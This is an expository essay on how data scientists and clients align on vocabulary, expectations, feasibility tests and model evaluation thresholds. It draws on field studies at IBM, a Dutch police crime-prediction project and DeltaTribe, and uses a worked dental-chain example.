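A data scientist in the same study started with the client's vocabulary instead. The client's staff already used the term "near match" and knew why near matches were important to the business, so he only had to show them how the code identified one. His presentation did this with a use case that mattered a great deal to them. He thought he had brought management up to date on the improved algorithm, but he doubted that they had followed how it combined several elements into one measure of closeness. Both stories come from the presenters themselves, so the comparison is only suggestive.

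Borrowing the client's word also has a risk, because staff may assume that the code defines a near match the same way they do. A simple check is to give them twenty pairs of records, ask which ones they would call near matches, and compare their answers with the code's output.

### What the theories predict

Common ground, a term from research on conversation, is the knowledge that people share and can count on each other to have. A shared mental model is a team's common understanding of its task and of who does what, which lets members anticipate what the others need to know. These ideas have three implications for a team choosing between remedies.

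Giving a definition isn't enough, because the speaker doesn't find out whether the listener would apply the word the same way. Asking the listener to use it on a real case shows this. Teaching also has to go in both directions, since each side has knowledge the other lacks. Finally, an understanding between the two sides may no longer hold a few months later. At IBM, people joined and left projects from phase to phase, and data scientists spent long periods building models out of the client's sight. One session at the start is unlikely to cover what changes during those periods.

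Piorkowski and colleagues used the theory of shared mental models to interpret what four employees told them, so their study can't confirm the theory. But the theory does offer a reason why an accurate explanation of recall might achieve so little.

### Remedies and their costs

IBM's projects usually began with the two sides teaching each other. The AI team explained the basics of machine learning, and the domain experts explained what the columns in the data meant and how the model should behave. One session with the experts was never enough, because the data scientists had new questions as they found patterns in the data. One team spent around four months querying the data and learning how the business worked, then interviewed sales representatives to check its observations, before it started on the first models. Nobody had a reliable way of teaching the client the basics, and the consultant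 described trying one explanation after another.

Some of that time improves the work. A data scientist whom Kross and Guo interviewed said that the more she learned about medicine, the better her questions became. She could ask a client whether a third factor might explain an apparent link between two others, and the answer could change how she built the model. Data scientists can be more selective about what they teach clients. Instead of a statistics course, an online bookseller needs to know that a few popular titles will probably account for most sales, because that limits what an analysis of the rest can show.

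Examples from the client's own cases make these sessions more useful, but they take time to prepare. The IBM slides that Piorkowski and colleagues examined each made a single point, usually in terms of the client's problem. To remind people of earlier discussions, the consultant also repeated a small version of one diagram, a table that sorts a model's predictions into right and wrong ones. Teams reused explanations when they could, but they couldn't search for old ones in their software, so they had to remember that a good example existed. A shared folder would be an easy improvement. It should include cases that the model gets wrong, because if a data scientist picks only clear successes, the client will learn to expect them.

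Regular meetings help the two sides notice when their understanding has diverged. Four of the people Nahar and colleagues interviewed recommended weekly meetings in which everyone presents their work, and five recommended training sessions to establish common terms. These are practitioners' opinions, and nobody measured the effect. Meetings also take a lot of time. One IBM data scientist counted about 20 collaborators on a project, ten from each side, and an hour a week for all of them would add up to half of one person's working week. It is probably better to hold a short weekly meeting for the few people whose decisions depend on each other, and to invite the rest when a definition is about to change.

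A glossary can record what the meetings settle. The IBM teams had two documents that came close to one. After two or three meetings at which the client's staff repeated their questions, a data scientist put the answers in a shared document. The teams also kept a record of domain knowledge for each project and went through it with the client, who could correct it. For the dental chain, a glossary might begin like this:

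| Term | What the clinics mean | What the AI team may assume | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next day | The next day the clinic is open | The next date in the calendar | The next day the clinic is open |
| Missed appointment | A chair left empty | A booking with the code "missed" | The patient did not come and gave less than 24 hours' notice |
| Patient | A person | A record, so someone registered at two clinics counts twice | A person, after merging duplicate records |
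| Performance | Fewer empty chairs | Accurate predictions, or a fast-loading screen | Avoid the word; write "absentees caught", "wasted calls" or "loading time" |

Each row affects what somebody builds. For example, to apply the agreed meaning of "missed appointment", the data scientist needs to know when each cancellation was made, and may not have asked for that data.

The glossary needs an owner, because an outdated definition is worse than none if people still trust it. At the dental chain this could be the product manager, who deals with both the experts and the engineers most often, but she shouldn't change what a booking code means without asking the practice manager. Keeping the glossary current takes little work, but it has to continue for as long as the product does. None of the field studies describes a glossary with a named owner, so the argument for having one is that it would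 probably catch misunderstandings.

### People who translate for a living

An organization can have a broker translate between the domain experts and the AI team instead of teaching everybody. Early in a project, the experts explained their field to an IBM strategy consultant, who then explained it to the data scientists.

Piorkowski and colleagues compare this arrangement to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it along. Suppose the practice manager tells a consultant that receptionists sometimes enter a missed appointment as a cancellation. If the consultant doesn't know that the model will learn from those codes, he may pass this on as "minor inconsistencies in data entry". That summary is accurate enough for most purposes, but it leaves out which entries are wrong, so the data scientist will see no reason to worry.

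The case for brokers is stronger when the two sides have no time to learn from each other. *Hacking with NPOs* (Hou and Wang, 2017) draws on observations of two civic data hackathons, short events that brought data scientists together with non-profit organizations. Student volunteers acted as brokers, which helped the two groups work together, particularly because they had only a day or two. The data scientists in Kross and Guo's study, whose projects lasted months or years, did their own translating. They had time to learn a client's field and could use what they learned directly in the analysis.

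Another option is to hire people who already know something about both fields. Some of the people Nahar and colleagues interviewed valued managers who understood both software engineering and machine learning, or software engineers who knew basic data science. Such people translate while doing their own jobs, so they don't add another intermediary. But they may be hard to find, and they may still not know the product's domain, such as dentistry.

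### Engineers whom AI companies send to customers

AI companies have recently spent heavily on forward-deployed engineers, a kind of broker who also writes code. Rijo (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineer*, defines the role as a software engineer who works inside a customer's organization to build a vendor's product into its systems. The role comes from the data-analysis company Palantir, which until 2016 had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* Forward-deployed engineers alternate between the customer's teams and the vendor's product teams, and they also do some selling.

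Job advertisements for the role grew by more than 800% in nine months of 2025, according to figures from the job site Indeed that Rijo cites. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers*, Liang (2026) connects the hiring to the industry's shift from building models to getting businesses to use them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has announced a $1 billion organization that will place thousands of engineers with customers, and OpenAI has set up a separate Deployment Company, according to TechRadar's August 2026 opinion piece *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* In October, in *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic*, Hale (2026) described the push as an attempt to prove that AI is worth the investment.

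The advantage of sending the builder to the customer, rather than a consultant, is that the person who hears about the cancellation code can also correct the data. He can also spend a morning at the front desk to see what else nobody has mentioned. But because he works for the vendor, he has less reason than an independent adviser to tell the dental chain if a simple rule would serve it nearly as well as a model. When he moves on to another customer, he takes his knowledge of the clinics with him unless he has written it down.

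Sometimes the client's owner helps send the engineers too. *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes Ode, a firm that Anthropic formed with the private-equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Ode has about 160 senior engineers, and private-equity firms are placing such engineers in companies they back. Staff at these companies might reasonably wonder whether an engineer who asks how they spend their day is there to help or assess them, and may say less as a result.

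This hiring suggests that vendors expect many customers to get little from a language model without help. It is weak evidence that the engineers prevent misunderstandings, because the reports give figures for money and jobs but don't compare projects with and without such an engineer.

### When the broker replaces the message

The best reason to be careful with brokers comes from *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022), a 31-month study of the introduction of a crime-prediction model in the Dutch police. Data scientists had built the model to predict where and when crimes such as burglary were likely, and police saw the results as coloured squares on a map. Intelligence officers, who had mostly looked up information in databases for their colleagues, now had to make the predictions useful to police managers.

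At first the intelligence officers copied everything into a list. To produce the weekly overview, an officer had to select time slots from a menu 168 times, and the managers found the result too long and vague to use. The intelligence officers then set out to learn more about both policing and the model. They asked police officers about the locks, the street lighting and the residents in each neighbourhood on the list, and got much better at giving managers what they needed.

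The intelligence officers had far less success with the model. They wanted to know whether last week's crimes counted for more than those of a year ago, and which variables had turned a particular square red. One said that even knowing the top three would help. But the data scientists worked in another building, met the officers about twice a year, and didn't think the officers needed to understand the technical side. The officers ended up guessing at the reasons for predictions, or replacing predictions with conclusions from their own database searches. By then, according to one officer, the managers always followed their recommendations.

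Waardenburg and colleagues attribute this mainly to the opacity of machine learning, since brokers can't translate what they have no means of understanding. That seems only partly right, because the distance between the data scientists and the intelligence officers may have contributed as much to the problem. The model was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. A data scientist could in principle have listed which of the 47 variables contributed most to each red square. The intelligence officers would then have known what the prediction was based on, though not why burglars went there, which was what the managers wanted to know.

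It isn't clear that the substitution made policing worse. The intelligence officers had learned a lot about their area, and this kind of fieldwork can't establish whether their judgement was better than the model's. The more general danger is that people believe they are acting on a model's predictions when they are acting on the broker's opinion, and that the data scientists never hear that someone is discarding those predictions.

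A project that uses a broker can guard against this with little effort. The broker can mark which parts of a recommendation come from the model and which are his own. Every few weeks, he can also explain a recent prediction to a domain expert while a data scientist listens, so that each can correct him. If he can't explain it, the team learns of the problem before he has to invent a reason.

### Whether a language model can translate

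Companies train language models on both medical texts and programming manuals, so a model might seem well suited to translating between domain experts and engineers. Shih, Mohanty and colleagues tried this with a tool called CellSync in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Domain Expert Inclusion* (2024). Each time a data scientist runs code that changes the data, a language model writes the domain expert a short summary in everyday language. Next to the summary, the expert sees a nine-by-nine grid of the data with the changes marked in colour, and can send the data scientist a comment.

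Ten pairs tried the tool in sessions of about two hours. Five of the experts worked in education and five in public health. The partners in each pair were in separate online rooms so that the expert had to rely on the tool. The experts said the summaries and grids helped them follow the work, though most participants found the dashboard hard to learn.

The experts' comments to the data scientists are more informative than their praise. Data scientists often fill in missing values with a plausible guess, but public health experts objected to doing this for a patient's region because healthcare differs so much across the United States. A team wants that kind of correction before it trains a model. Many experts also asked why the data scientist had replaced one column of categories with several yes-or-no columns. At the dental chain, for example, "treatment" might become "filling, yes or no"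 and "check-up, yes or no". The summary showed the experts what had changed but not why, so they had to ask a person.

Shih and colleagues recorded the sessions and interviewed the pairs. They didn't test how well the experts understood the changes or compare them with experts who had no such tool, so the study doesn't show how much the translation helped. The study used text-davinci-003, a now very old OpenAI model, which sometimes invented the contents of a data set from its name until the researchers instructed it not to guess. Current models would write much better summaries, but the code often doesn't show the reason for a step.

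Later tools explain jargon as people hear it. In *Exploring the Design Space of Real-time LLM Knowledge Support Systems* (2025), Liu, Shah and colleagues built a tool that detects jargon in a video and explains it on screen. They tested formats such as definitions, metaphors, images and tables. *Personalized Real-time Jargon Support for Online Meetings* (2025) describes a tool that works during live conversations and chooses which terms to define based on the listener's background. The tool's designers first ran a two-week diary study in which 16 professionals at a large technology company recorded the jargon they came across.

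Such tools should make it less embarrassing not to know what "recall" means. They are less suited to terms like "performance" or "next day", because software that skips words the listener already knows will tend to skip these. Watching a video alone also gives people no chance to agree on a meaning with someone who can object.

*Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers*, in The Information, reports that Google says AI can do part of the job, while its competitors spend billions on hiring people for it. This is easy to believe for the coding, but a language model may be more useful for agreeing on words as a source of test cases than as a go-between. The dental chain's product manager could ask one for twenty awkward bookings, such as a patient who arrives 25 minutes late and gets sent home, or one who cancels at eight and rebooks for the same afternoon. The practice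 manager and the data scientist would then decide separately which count as missed appointments, and every case they disagree on should go in the glossary. This would take about ten minutes, though nobody appears to have tested it.

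## Setting expectations about results and time

Even after the dental chain's director and her AI team agree on what counts as a missed appointment, she may expect the list to be right every morning, improve every month and be ready by 1 March. These expectations would be reasonable for a booking system. Clients bring them to machine-learning projects too, and ten of the 45 people Nahar and Lewis interviewed said they had to correct these expectations by teaching clients what the technology can do.

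### No errors and steady progress

The project manager wanted to claim that a product had no false positives, which is easy to achieve because a model that flags no one has none. If the director insisted on no wasted calls, the list would shrink to a few patients who almost never turn up, and most of the week's 100 absentees would get no call.

Clients who are used to hand-written rules may find errors especially hard to accept. A consultant at IBM told Piorkowski and colleagues about a client's team that would look at one factor in a record and say it should always produce a match. A rule can work that way, but a model weighs the factor against everything else in the record, so two records that share it can get different answers.

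After a round of work that had not improved the model at all, the same consultant said he struggled to convince the client that "we weren't actually doing anything wrong and nothing was broken". In ordinary software, a week's work usually produces something visible, such as a new screen. A data scientist can spend the week testing a sensible idea and find that it doesn't help. That result is useful because nobody has to try the idea again, but the client sees the same accuracy figure as last week.

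The IBM teams also built models that did worse than the best results they had already shown the client. They looked for likely causes or prepared other approaches for the next round, so they had a plan to discuss. They could have avoided some of this by showing the client typical results instead of their best ones.

### Why nobody can name a date

Nineteen of Nahar and Lewis's interviewees said uncertainty about the model made it hard to estimate how long the work would take. The dental chain's software engineer can estimate the link to the booking system from similar links he has built, but the data scientist doesn't know whether the booking records contain enough information to predict who will miss an appointment. People miss appointments because a child is ill or a bus doesn't come, and the records contain no sign of either. If most absences are like this, no method will predict them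 well, however long she works.

Even after weeks of work, it is hard to tell from outside whether a team's data don't contain the answer or the team just hasn't had the right idea yet. This was true of the data scientist at CarCorp when he kept failing to split credit scores at 500.

A team can therefore usually promise a date or a level of accuracy, but not both. If the date is fixed, the client gets whatever model exists by then. Three of Nahar and Lewis's interviewees described deploying poor models because time had run out, and another described postponing or cancelling deployments. Five said that managers who knew little about machine learning made estimating even harder.

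Changing the project method helps only a little. For modelling, INFORMS's *Principles for Successful Analytics Projects* (2024) recommends Kanban, in which people start a new task when they finish the last one. The more popular Scrum has a team commit to a batch of work for a fixed period, which suits data scientists less well because they keep discovering new variables and data sources. This is a practitioner's preference, and the director still won't know from it whether she will have her list in March.

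Some sellers do promise results by a deadline. Kahn (2022), in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, profiled the chief executive of Aible, a software company that promised customers they wouldn't have to pay unless they saw a positive business impact within 30 days. Aible examines a customer's data before saying what is realistic, because otherwise, as the chief executive put it, "people ask for the flying car". Such a guarantee is much safer for a seller who can choose the question after seeing the data, but it is less useful to a client who needs an answer to one particular question.

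### Products that start from hype

Mailach and Siegmund analysed 73 recordings of talks from 2020 to 2022. The most common theme, which they found in 34 recordings, was companies starting products because machine learning was fashionable. Some companies believed that everything would benefit from machine learning but had no plan for how. Others knew exactly what they wanted, then discovered that they had "zero training data". Others kept building proofs of concept, small trials meant to show that an idea can work, and never turned them into products. One speaker called this "proof-of-concept-hell". Even a successful trial might never become a product if users didn't need it, or if the data scientists had spent months improving an accuracy figure that had little to do with the business.

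Speakers blamed managers who didn't understand how machine learning differs from ordinary software and underestimated the engineering needed around a model. Managers were also under pressure from competitors. One speaker recalled that, from about 2016 to 2019, executives felt they had to do machine learning partly to have something to talk about over coffee with their peers.

Once such a project is under way, managers and data scientists can easily come into conflict. At one company, executives saw the data science team as "a money suck" that kept asking for data and put nothing into production. Some data scientists also felt they were producing nothing of value, which speakers connected with burnout. Another speaker reported getting hate mail from data scientists for writing that their work must show a return on investment. Only seven recordings dealt with this conflict, but most speakers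 were managers or team leaders, who may be reluctant to discuss their own conflicts in public.

Mailach and Siegmund attribute the conflict partly to the lack of a standard process that managers can follow, and partly to how data scientists report their work. One data scientist showed a marketing team a nearly unlabelled graph of prediction error, and the team looked at it as if "meeting an alien". Speakers recommended documenting the work as it happens and reporting it in terms of business goals. This takes perhaps an hour a week and gives both sides a record to refer to when three months of experiments have produced no product.

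Speakers advised stopping hype-driven projects early by using ordinary software wherever it is good enough and screening ideas before they reach a data scientist. At one company, an idea went first to the sales staff, then to a subject expert who knew some data analysis, and then through a tool that builds models automatically, to see whether prediction was possible. Another suggestion was a written proposal that estimates feasibility and lists the available data, for several departments to review. Screening saves the data scientist's time, but if she sees an idea last, the sales staff may already have promised the customer something she can't build.

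### Where the failure rates come from

Clients also hear that nearly all AI projects fail. Nahar and Lewis open their paper with a 2019 report by the news site VentureBeat that 87% of machine-learning projects fail. Mailach and Siegmund cite the same article, but its title is about why 87% of data science projects "never make it into production". Those projects didn't necessarily fail, because a team that abandons a hopeless idea after three weeks also puts nothing into production. Kahn gives a range of 83% to 92% from surveys he doesn't name. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that another popular figure, 85%, began as a 2018 forecast by the research firm Gartner that 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias.

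The claim that 80% of AI projects fail is usually attributed to RAND, an American research organization. RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) draws on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. Interviews like these can't measure how many projects fail. The 80% comes from other estimates that the report cites, as ITPro makes clear, although TechSpot presented it as the report's own result.

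RAND's account of the causes is more useful. The top cause it lists is misunderstanding about which problem the project should solve, ahead of poor data, weak infrastructure and immature technology. RAND also found that many leaders are unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring, cleaning and exploring their data, and it advises them to commit each team to one problem for at least a year. RAND heard only from the technical side, so its ranking has the same bias as most of the field studies.

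The most famous figure, 95%, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, a group then at MIT. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of AI pilot programmes achieved rapid revenue growth and that most of the rest had little or no measurable effect on profit. *The GenAI Divide* drew on interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of about 300 public AI projects. It found that 60% of organizations had looked into AI tools for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had implemented one successfully. The 95% is all the other organizations, including the 80% that never ran a pilot.

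Among organizations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded (5 out of 20). For general-purpose chatbots, however, Challapally and colleagues divide by the number of pilots and report a success rate of about 83%. If they had used the same method for both kinds of tool, the famous figure would have been a 75% failure rate.

They also counted a tool as successful only if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so one that merely paid for itself would not have qualified. Yet the report's summary says 95% of organizations are getting "zero return". Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes the business professor Kevin Werbach, who objected to this inference and called on the project to release its data or retract the report.

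In 2026, Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours added that 5% of 52 organizations is only two or three, and that the people behind the report were developing or selling the kind of AI system it recommends. The small sample weakens the corrected figure too. If about three of ten pilots succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Neither a client who has heard "95% fail" nor a vendor who replies that a quarter succeed has much evidence about how their own project will go.

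More recent surveys are larger, but most come from firms that advise on AI, invest in it or sell it. They include McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the venture capital firm Madrona's *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (2026), and a survey by Reuters Insights and the AI company Scale AI, summarized by Winsome Marketing. The consultancy Bain ran a slightly earlier one. The surveys' headline results vary widely because they count different things.

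| Survey | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bain, third quarter of 2025 | About 80% | Cases in which generative AI met or exceeded expectations, at companies making meaningful use of it |
| McKinsey, 2026 | 44%, up from 38% a year earlier | Respondents who say AI is scaling across their enterprise |
| Madrona, 2026 | 17% | Enterprises that put at least half of their AI pilots into production in 12 months |
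| Reuters Insights and Scale AI, second quarter of 2026 | 6.5% (32 of 494) | Large organizations with AI in most functions, over half of their pilots in production, and results well ahead of target |

Madrona's survey comes closest to answering a client's likely question, which is whether a pilot will go into production. More than a third of the enterprises it surveyed put fewer than one in four pilots into production, and only 1% put in more than three in four. Clients should probably plan for a pilot that may well not be in everyday use a year later. The survey doesn't show how many of the stopped pilots deserved to be stopped. Some pilots stall because connecting, securing and maintaining the system turn out to be much harder than the pilot suggested, according to a Deloitte survey covered in TechCentral.ie's *AI trials flopping due to lack of dedication, says Deloitte* (2026).

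### When a demonstration takes an afternoon

Before language models, a team often worked for weeks before it had anything to show, and by then it knew something about how well the model did on the client's data. Now somebody can write a prompt, add the dental chain's price list and opening hours, and that same afternoon show the director an assistant that answers patients' questions. The demonstration will probably impress the director, but the person giving it chose the questions, so the director doesn't know how the assistant will respond to a patient who asks the price of a filling and mentions in passing that his jaw has been swelling since yesterday.

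Buyers have learned to discount demonstrations. In the first half of 2025, one chief information officer told Challapally and colleagues that he had seen dozens that year, and that "maybe one or two are genuinely useful". Models and demonstrations are much better now, but Madrona's figures suggest that in 2026 it was still far easier to start a pilot than to put it into everyday use.

Expectations can also be too low. Wiblin points out that the pilots behind the 95% figure ran on models from 2024, which were far weaker than today's. A client who tried a chatbot then and decided it couldn't handle dental insurance may well be wrong by now. A judgement like this can also go out of date during a single project. Large companies in Challapally and colleagues' sample took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full implementation, and suppliers often release a stronger model sooner than that.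 Stronger models could explain why McKinsey's figure rose from 38% to 44% in a year, though companies may simply have had more practice.

A team should treat a failed test of a language model as a result for that model only. If the team keeps the test cases, it can rerun them whenever a better model comes out, and an expert will need a few hours to read the answers. It shouldn't promise the client that the next model will fix the problem, because nobody can predict when a model will.

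### Four remedies and their costs

**The easiest remedy is to have a data scientist present when someone makes a commitment.** It takes some hours of her time in meetings, many of which will lead to no project. Stanford HAI describes a field study in which researchers spent 2019 to 2023 with developers at a fashion company. One of the researchers, Arvind Karunakaran, traces the projects' shortcomings to the "very early stages of interaction" between developers and other employees. This supports early contact in general, but it doesn't show that attending such meetings is enough.

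The data scientist can give a range instead of a promise. She might say that similar projects have caught between 40% and 65% of absentees, and that she can narrow this down in three weeks. Some clients will remember only the 65%, and a rival who offers a single confident number may win the contract. She also needs to update the range as the work proceeds. Four of Nahar and Lewis's interviewees recommended involving clients in every phase, so that the clients can see a missed deadline coming.

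**Trying an early prototype on the client's hard cases** is usually the best use of the first week for a language-model product. The practice manager could bring twenty questions that new receptionists get wrong and twenty ordinary ones, because a prototype tested only on hard cases will look worse than it is. This takes perhaps a day of the manager's time. The director may lose interest when she sees the failures, but it is better that she sees them before she has paid for the product.

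**Teams should run a feasibility test with a time limit and a stopping rule.** Five of Nahar and Lewis's interviewees recommended extra buffer time or a fixed period for research at the start. The test delays a feasible product by several weeks, and the client has to pay for it even if the product turns out not to be feasible. In a chapter on testing AI ideas, the publisher Manning warns that a proof of concept mainly shows whether something is technically possible, and may not show whether people will use it or whether the economics make sense. A team should at least work out the economics before the test, since they determine how good the model has to be.

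### A three-week test at the dental chain

Phoning everyone who missed their previous appointment already reaches 45 of the week's 100 absentees with 150 calls, so a model has to improve on that by enough to justify its cost.

Suppose the list would cost $40,000 to build and $10,000 a year to run, and the director wants her money back within two years. The list then has to earn $30,000 a year, or $600 a week if the clinics open 50 weeks a year. If an empty chair costs her $150, the model has to fill four more chairs a week than the simple rule does. One call in three persuades an absentee to come, so the model has to catch 12 more absentees a week than the rule, or 57 in total.

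The test takes nine days of the data scientist's time, two of the software engineer's and one of the practice manager's, spread over three weeks. At an average of $800 a day, that comes to $9,600. The team agrees beforehand on when to stop:

| Working days | What the team does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The engineer extracts two years of bookings | The system doesn't record when patients cancelled, so nobody can tell who gave less than 24 hours' notice |
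| 4–5 | The practice manager and the data scientist go through 100 cancellations | They can't tell which ones were really missed appointments |
| 6–15 | The data scientist trains two standard models on the older bookings and tests them on the latest ten weeks | The better model catches fewer than 50 absentees a week |

If the better model catches 57 or more, the director pays for the product. If it catches between 50 and 56, the data scientist gets four more days, costing $3,200, to try one idea she named in advance. If the model still catches fewer than 57 after that, the project stops. The team needs to agree on this before the test because the data scientist will always have another idea afterward, and it may be a good one.

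Even if the model catches an average of 59 a week, the director shouldn't expect 59 every week. With chance variation alone, the number would fall between about 51 and 67 in nine weeks out of ten, so the data scientist should give her that range.

The test costs about a quarter of the $40,000 it might save, so it is worth running if the model has more than about a one in four chance of falling short, assuming none of the work is reusable. A team that has already built the same list for three other dental chains could reasonably skip the test.

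The test can't show whether one call in three persuades someone to come. To find out, the receptionists can phone a random half of the patients the simple rule picks out and compare how many from each half turn up. They can do this during the same three weeks, without any model. If the calls persuade only one absentee in five, the model will have to identify 65 a week instead of 57.

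## Deciding what counts as good enough

The dental chain's target of 57 absentees a week came from the cost of the list and the cost of an empty chair. The data scientists whom Passi and Jackson watched in 2017 seem to have had no such target when they set out to predict which customers of DeltaTribe (a pseudonym) would cancel. DeltaTribe, a subsidiary of the same e-commerce company that owned CarCorp, sold online customer-management services to thousands of businesses, including medical and veterinary ones.

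### Two low scores and a ranked list

Two data scientists had each built a model. One learned from two years of monthly records showing which services each customer had switched on. The other learned from records of customers' daily actions, such as which modules they opened, but it had much less history because the company overwrote those records every day. The first model scored about 20% and the second about 30%. The director of data science was disappointed in both. Parth, a business analyst at DeltaTribe, had expected 80% or 90% and said the real figures shattered his expectations.

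The scores didn't improve, but the team gradually stopped treating them as important. One of the data scientists pointed out that customers leave for reasons that don't appear in any record, such as an order from the boss. The project manager argued that even with poor results, the client knew more than it had before. The team had at first labelled each customer as likely or unlikely to cancel, which drew attention to the incorrect labels. It now gave each customer a probability of cancelling and listed the highest first. The director said openly that this was a way to play down the 30%.

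Sorting the list also helped the client, who could start at the top and stop when further calls were no longer worth making. But it didn't make the predictions better, and somebody still had to decide where to stop.

In June the team presented the results to Parth and a second analyst, Charles, including a list of the factors that most influenced the predictions, such as how much a customer used the software. Within minutes both analysts called the results useful. Performance measures came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody looked at any individual customer's account. When the director asked whether the results matched their gut feeling, Charles answered, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on." The analysts agreed to run pilot tests to see whether using the list reduced cancellations, which is where Passi and Jackson's account of the project ends.

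### When the reasons look right

Intuition catches some mistakes. If the models had relied mostly on customers' account numbers, the analysts would have been right to suspect a fault. But a list of factors shows what a model relied on, not how often it was right. Customers who barely use a service are probably more likely to drop it, so a poor model and a good one could easily produce the same plausible list.

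Charles's reason for approving the results could also have been a reason to reject them. If DeltaTribe's staff already focused on these factors, the models may mostly have found customers the staff would have found anyway. Business staff there rejected another model because its results completely matched what they already knew and gave them "no new information".

The team also had an explanation for mismatches. Parth asked why a factor that DeltaTribe considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager replied that the business might already be acting on it, so it no longer predicted who would leave. This can happen if, for example, staff phone everyone with a billing complaint and fix the problem, so that billing complaints stop leading to cancellations. But if people accept this argument for any missing factor, they will treat familiar factors as evidence for the model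 without ever counting their absence against it. The team could have tested the explanation by checking whether the factor predicted cancellations in the oldest monthly records, if those records included it.

CarCorp's business team, by contrast, refused even to pilot a model with a much higher score. The company's data scientist eventually reached 76% when picking out people with credit scores above 500, but only after he deleted everyone in the range that straddled 500. He had used a neural network and couldn't explain why it judged a particular person as it did. The business team's project manager felt that the data scientists had merely asked, "do you like these numbers?"

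The refusal was probably sensible, though the deleted cases were a better reason for it than the missing explanation. The 76% score didn't cover the people who were hardest to classify, and CarCorp would have kept receiving such cases. The analysts accepted the lower score for a pilot because the reasons looked familiar, which is striking even though the two scores come from different tasks and aren't comparable. Nobody in either project seems to have compared the result with a level agreed beforehand.

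### What a score of 80% would have bought

Accuracy normally means the share of all predictions that are correct. According to a footnote in Passi and Jackson's paper, the DeltaTribe team used the word for the share of flagged customers who actually canceled, which is precision. The difference matters a lot when few people cancel. If 5% of customers cancel in a given month, a model that flags nobody is 95% accurate, so an accuracy of 30% would be terrible, but a precision of 30% might be quite good.

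The project manager complained that when he reported 90% accuracy, business teams took it to mean a 90% chance that the flagged customers would leave. They may have read the number correctly if it was precision, the share of flagged customers who do leave, because 90% would then be the average chance across the list. Their reading would be wrong for accuracy in the ordinary sense, which is the share of all predictions that are correct.

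Precision doesn't count the cancellers whom a model misses, and these mattered most to Jasper, DeltaTribe's chief technology officer. He gave the example of the 2,700 customers his staff contacted each month. If someone could assure him that all 500 likely cancellers were among them, he said, "that's gold for me". A list of 1,000 customers that included all 500 would be better still, but he was willing to wait for that. The last row of this table is invented, to show what the score Parth hoped for might look like:

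| List | Customers to contact | Cancellers among them | Precision | Recall | Cancellers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper's first goal | 2,700 | 500 | 18.5% | 100% | 0 |
| Jasper's later goal | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Invented example | 300 | 240 | 80% | 48% | 260 |

With the invented list, more than half of the people who cancel would leave without hearing from anyone. Given his priorities, Jasper should prefer the first list, even though it has lower precision than either of the team's models.

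The models may still have been poor. Passi and Jackson don't report the models' recall, so a precision of 30% could mean that a model flagged 1,667 customers, 500 of whom would cancel, or only 100, 30 of whom would cancel. The first model would have spared Jasper's staff about a thousand contacts a month, but the second would have been nearly useless to him.

The data scientists had tuned their models for specificity, the share of loyal customers whom a model correctly doesn't flag, because they wanted to avoid wasting the staff's time. But the simplest way to raise specificity is to flag fewer customers, which tends to miss some of the cancellers Jasper wanted to reach first. He explained his priorities in an interview in November, five months after the results meeting, and it isn't clear whether the data scientists had heard them by then.

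### Setting the threshold from the costs

The best place to stop on a ranked list depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Suppose a customer has a probability *p* of cancelling. Contacting her is worthwhile if the expected cost of leaving her alone is higher than the expected cost of a needless call:

*p* × cost of a missed case > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives the threshold above which staff should make contact:

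threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a call from DeltaTribe costs $10 in staff time, a customer who stays is worth $1,000, and a call persuades one in five cancellers to stay. Calling a canceller then earns an average of $200 minus the $10 for the call, so missing one costs $190. Calling someone who wasn't going to cancel wastes $10. Calling is therefore worthwhile when a customer's chance of cancelling is above 10 ÷ (10 + 190), or 5%.

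At this threshold, calling 20 customers costs $200, and a one-in-five chance of keeping the one who would have cancelled is also worth $200, so calls to customers above the threshold make money. The threshold may still seem absurdly low to the client, since 19 of those 20 customers would have stayed anyway.

The same costs show what each of the three lists is worth per month, and how much depends on the price of a contact:

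| List | At $10 per contact (threshold 5%) | At $40 per contact (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 customers, 500 cancellers | $73,000 | −$8,000 |
| 1,000 customers, 500 cancellers | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| 300 customers, 240 cancellers | $45,000 | $36,000 |

If a contact costs $10, the list with 80% precision is the worst of the three. At $40, it is much better than Jasper's first goal, which loses money. The two are equally good at about $22. Parth's preference for a high score could therefore have been right, but nobody could tell without knowing what a contact cost.

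Medical researchers compare models in much the same way, with a method known as decision curve analysis. They calculate a model's net benefit at a threshold *t*, where *n* is the number of people in the test:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 5%, the last fraction is 1/19, so finding one real case offsets 19 false alarms. Clients often can't give an exact threshold, but they may be able to give a range, such as 5% to 20%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging a model's performance over only that range. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, averages over all thresholds, including ones the client would never use.

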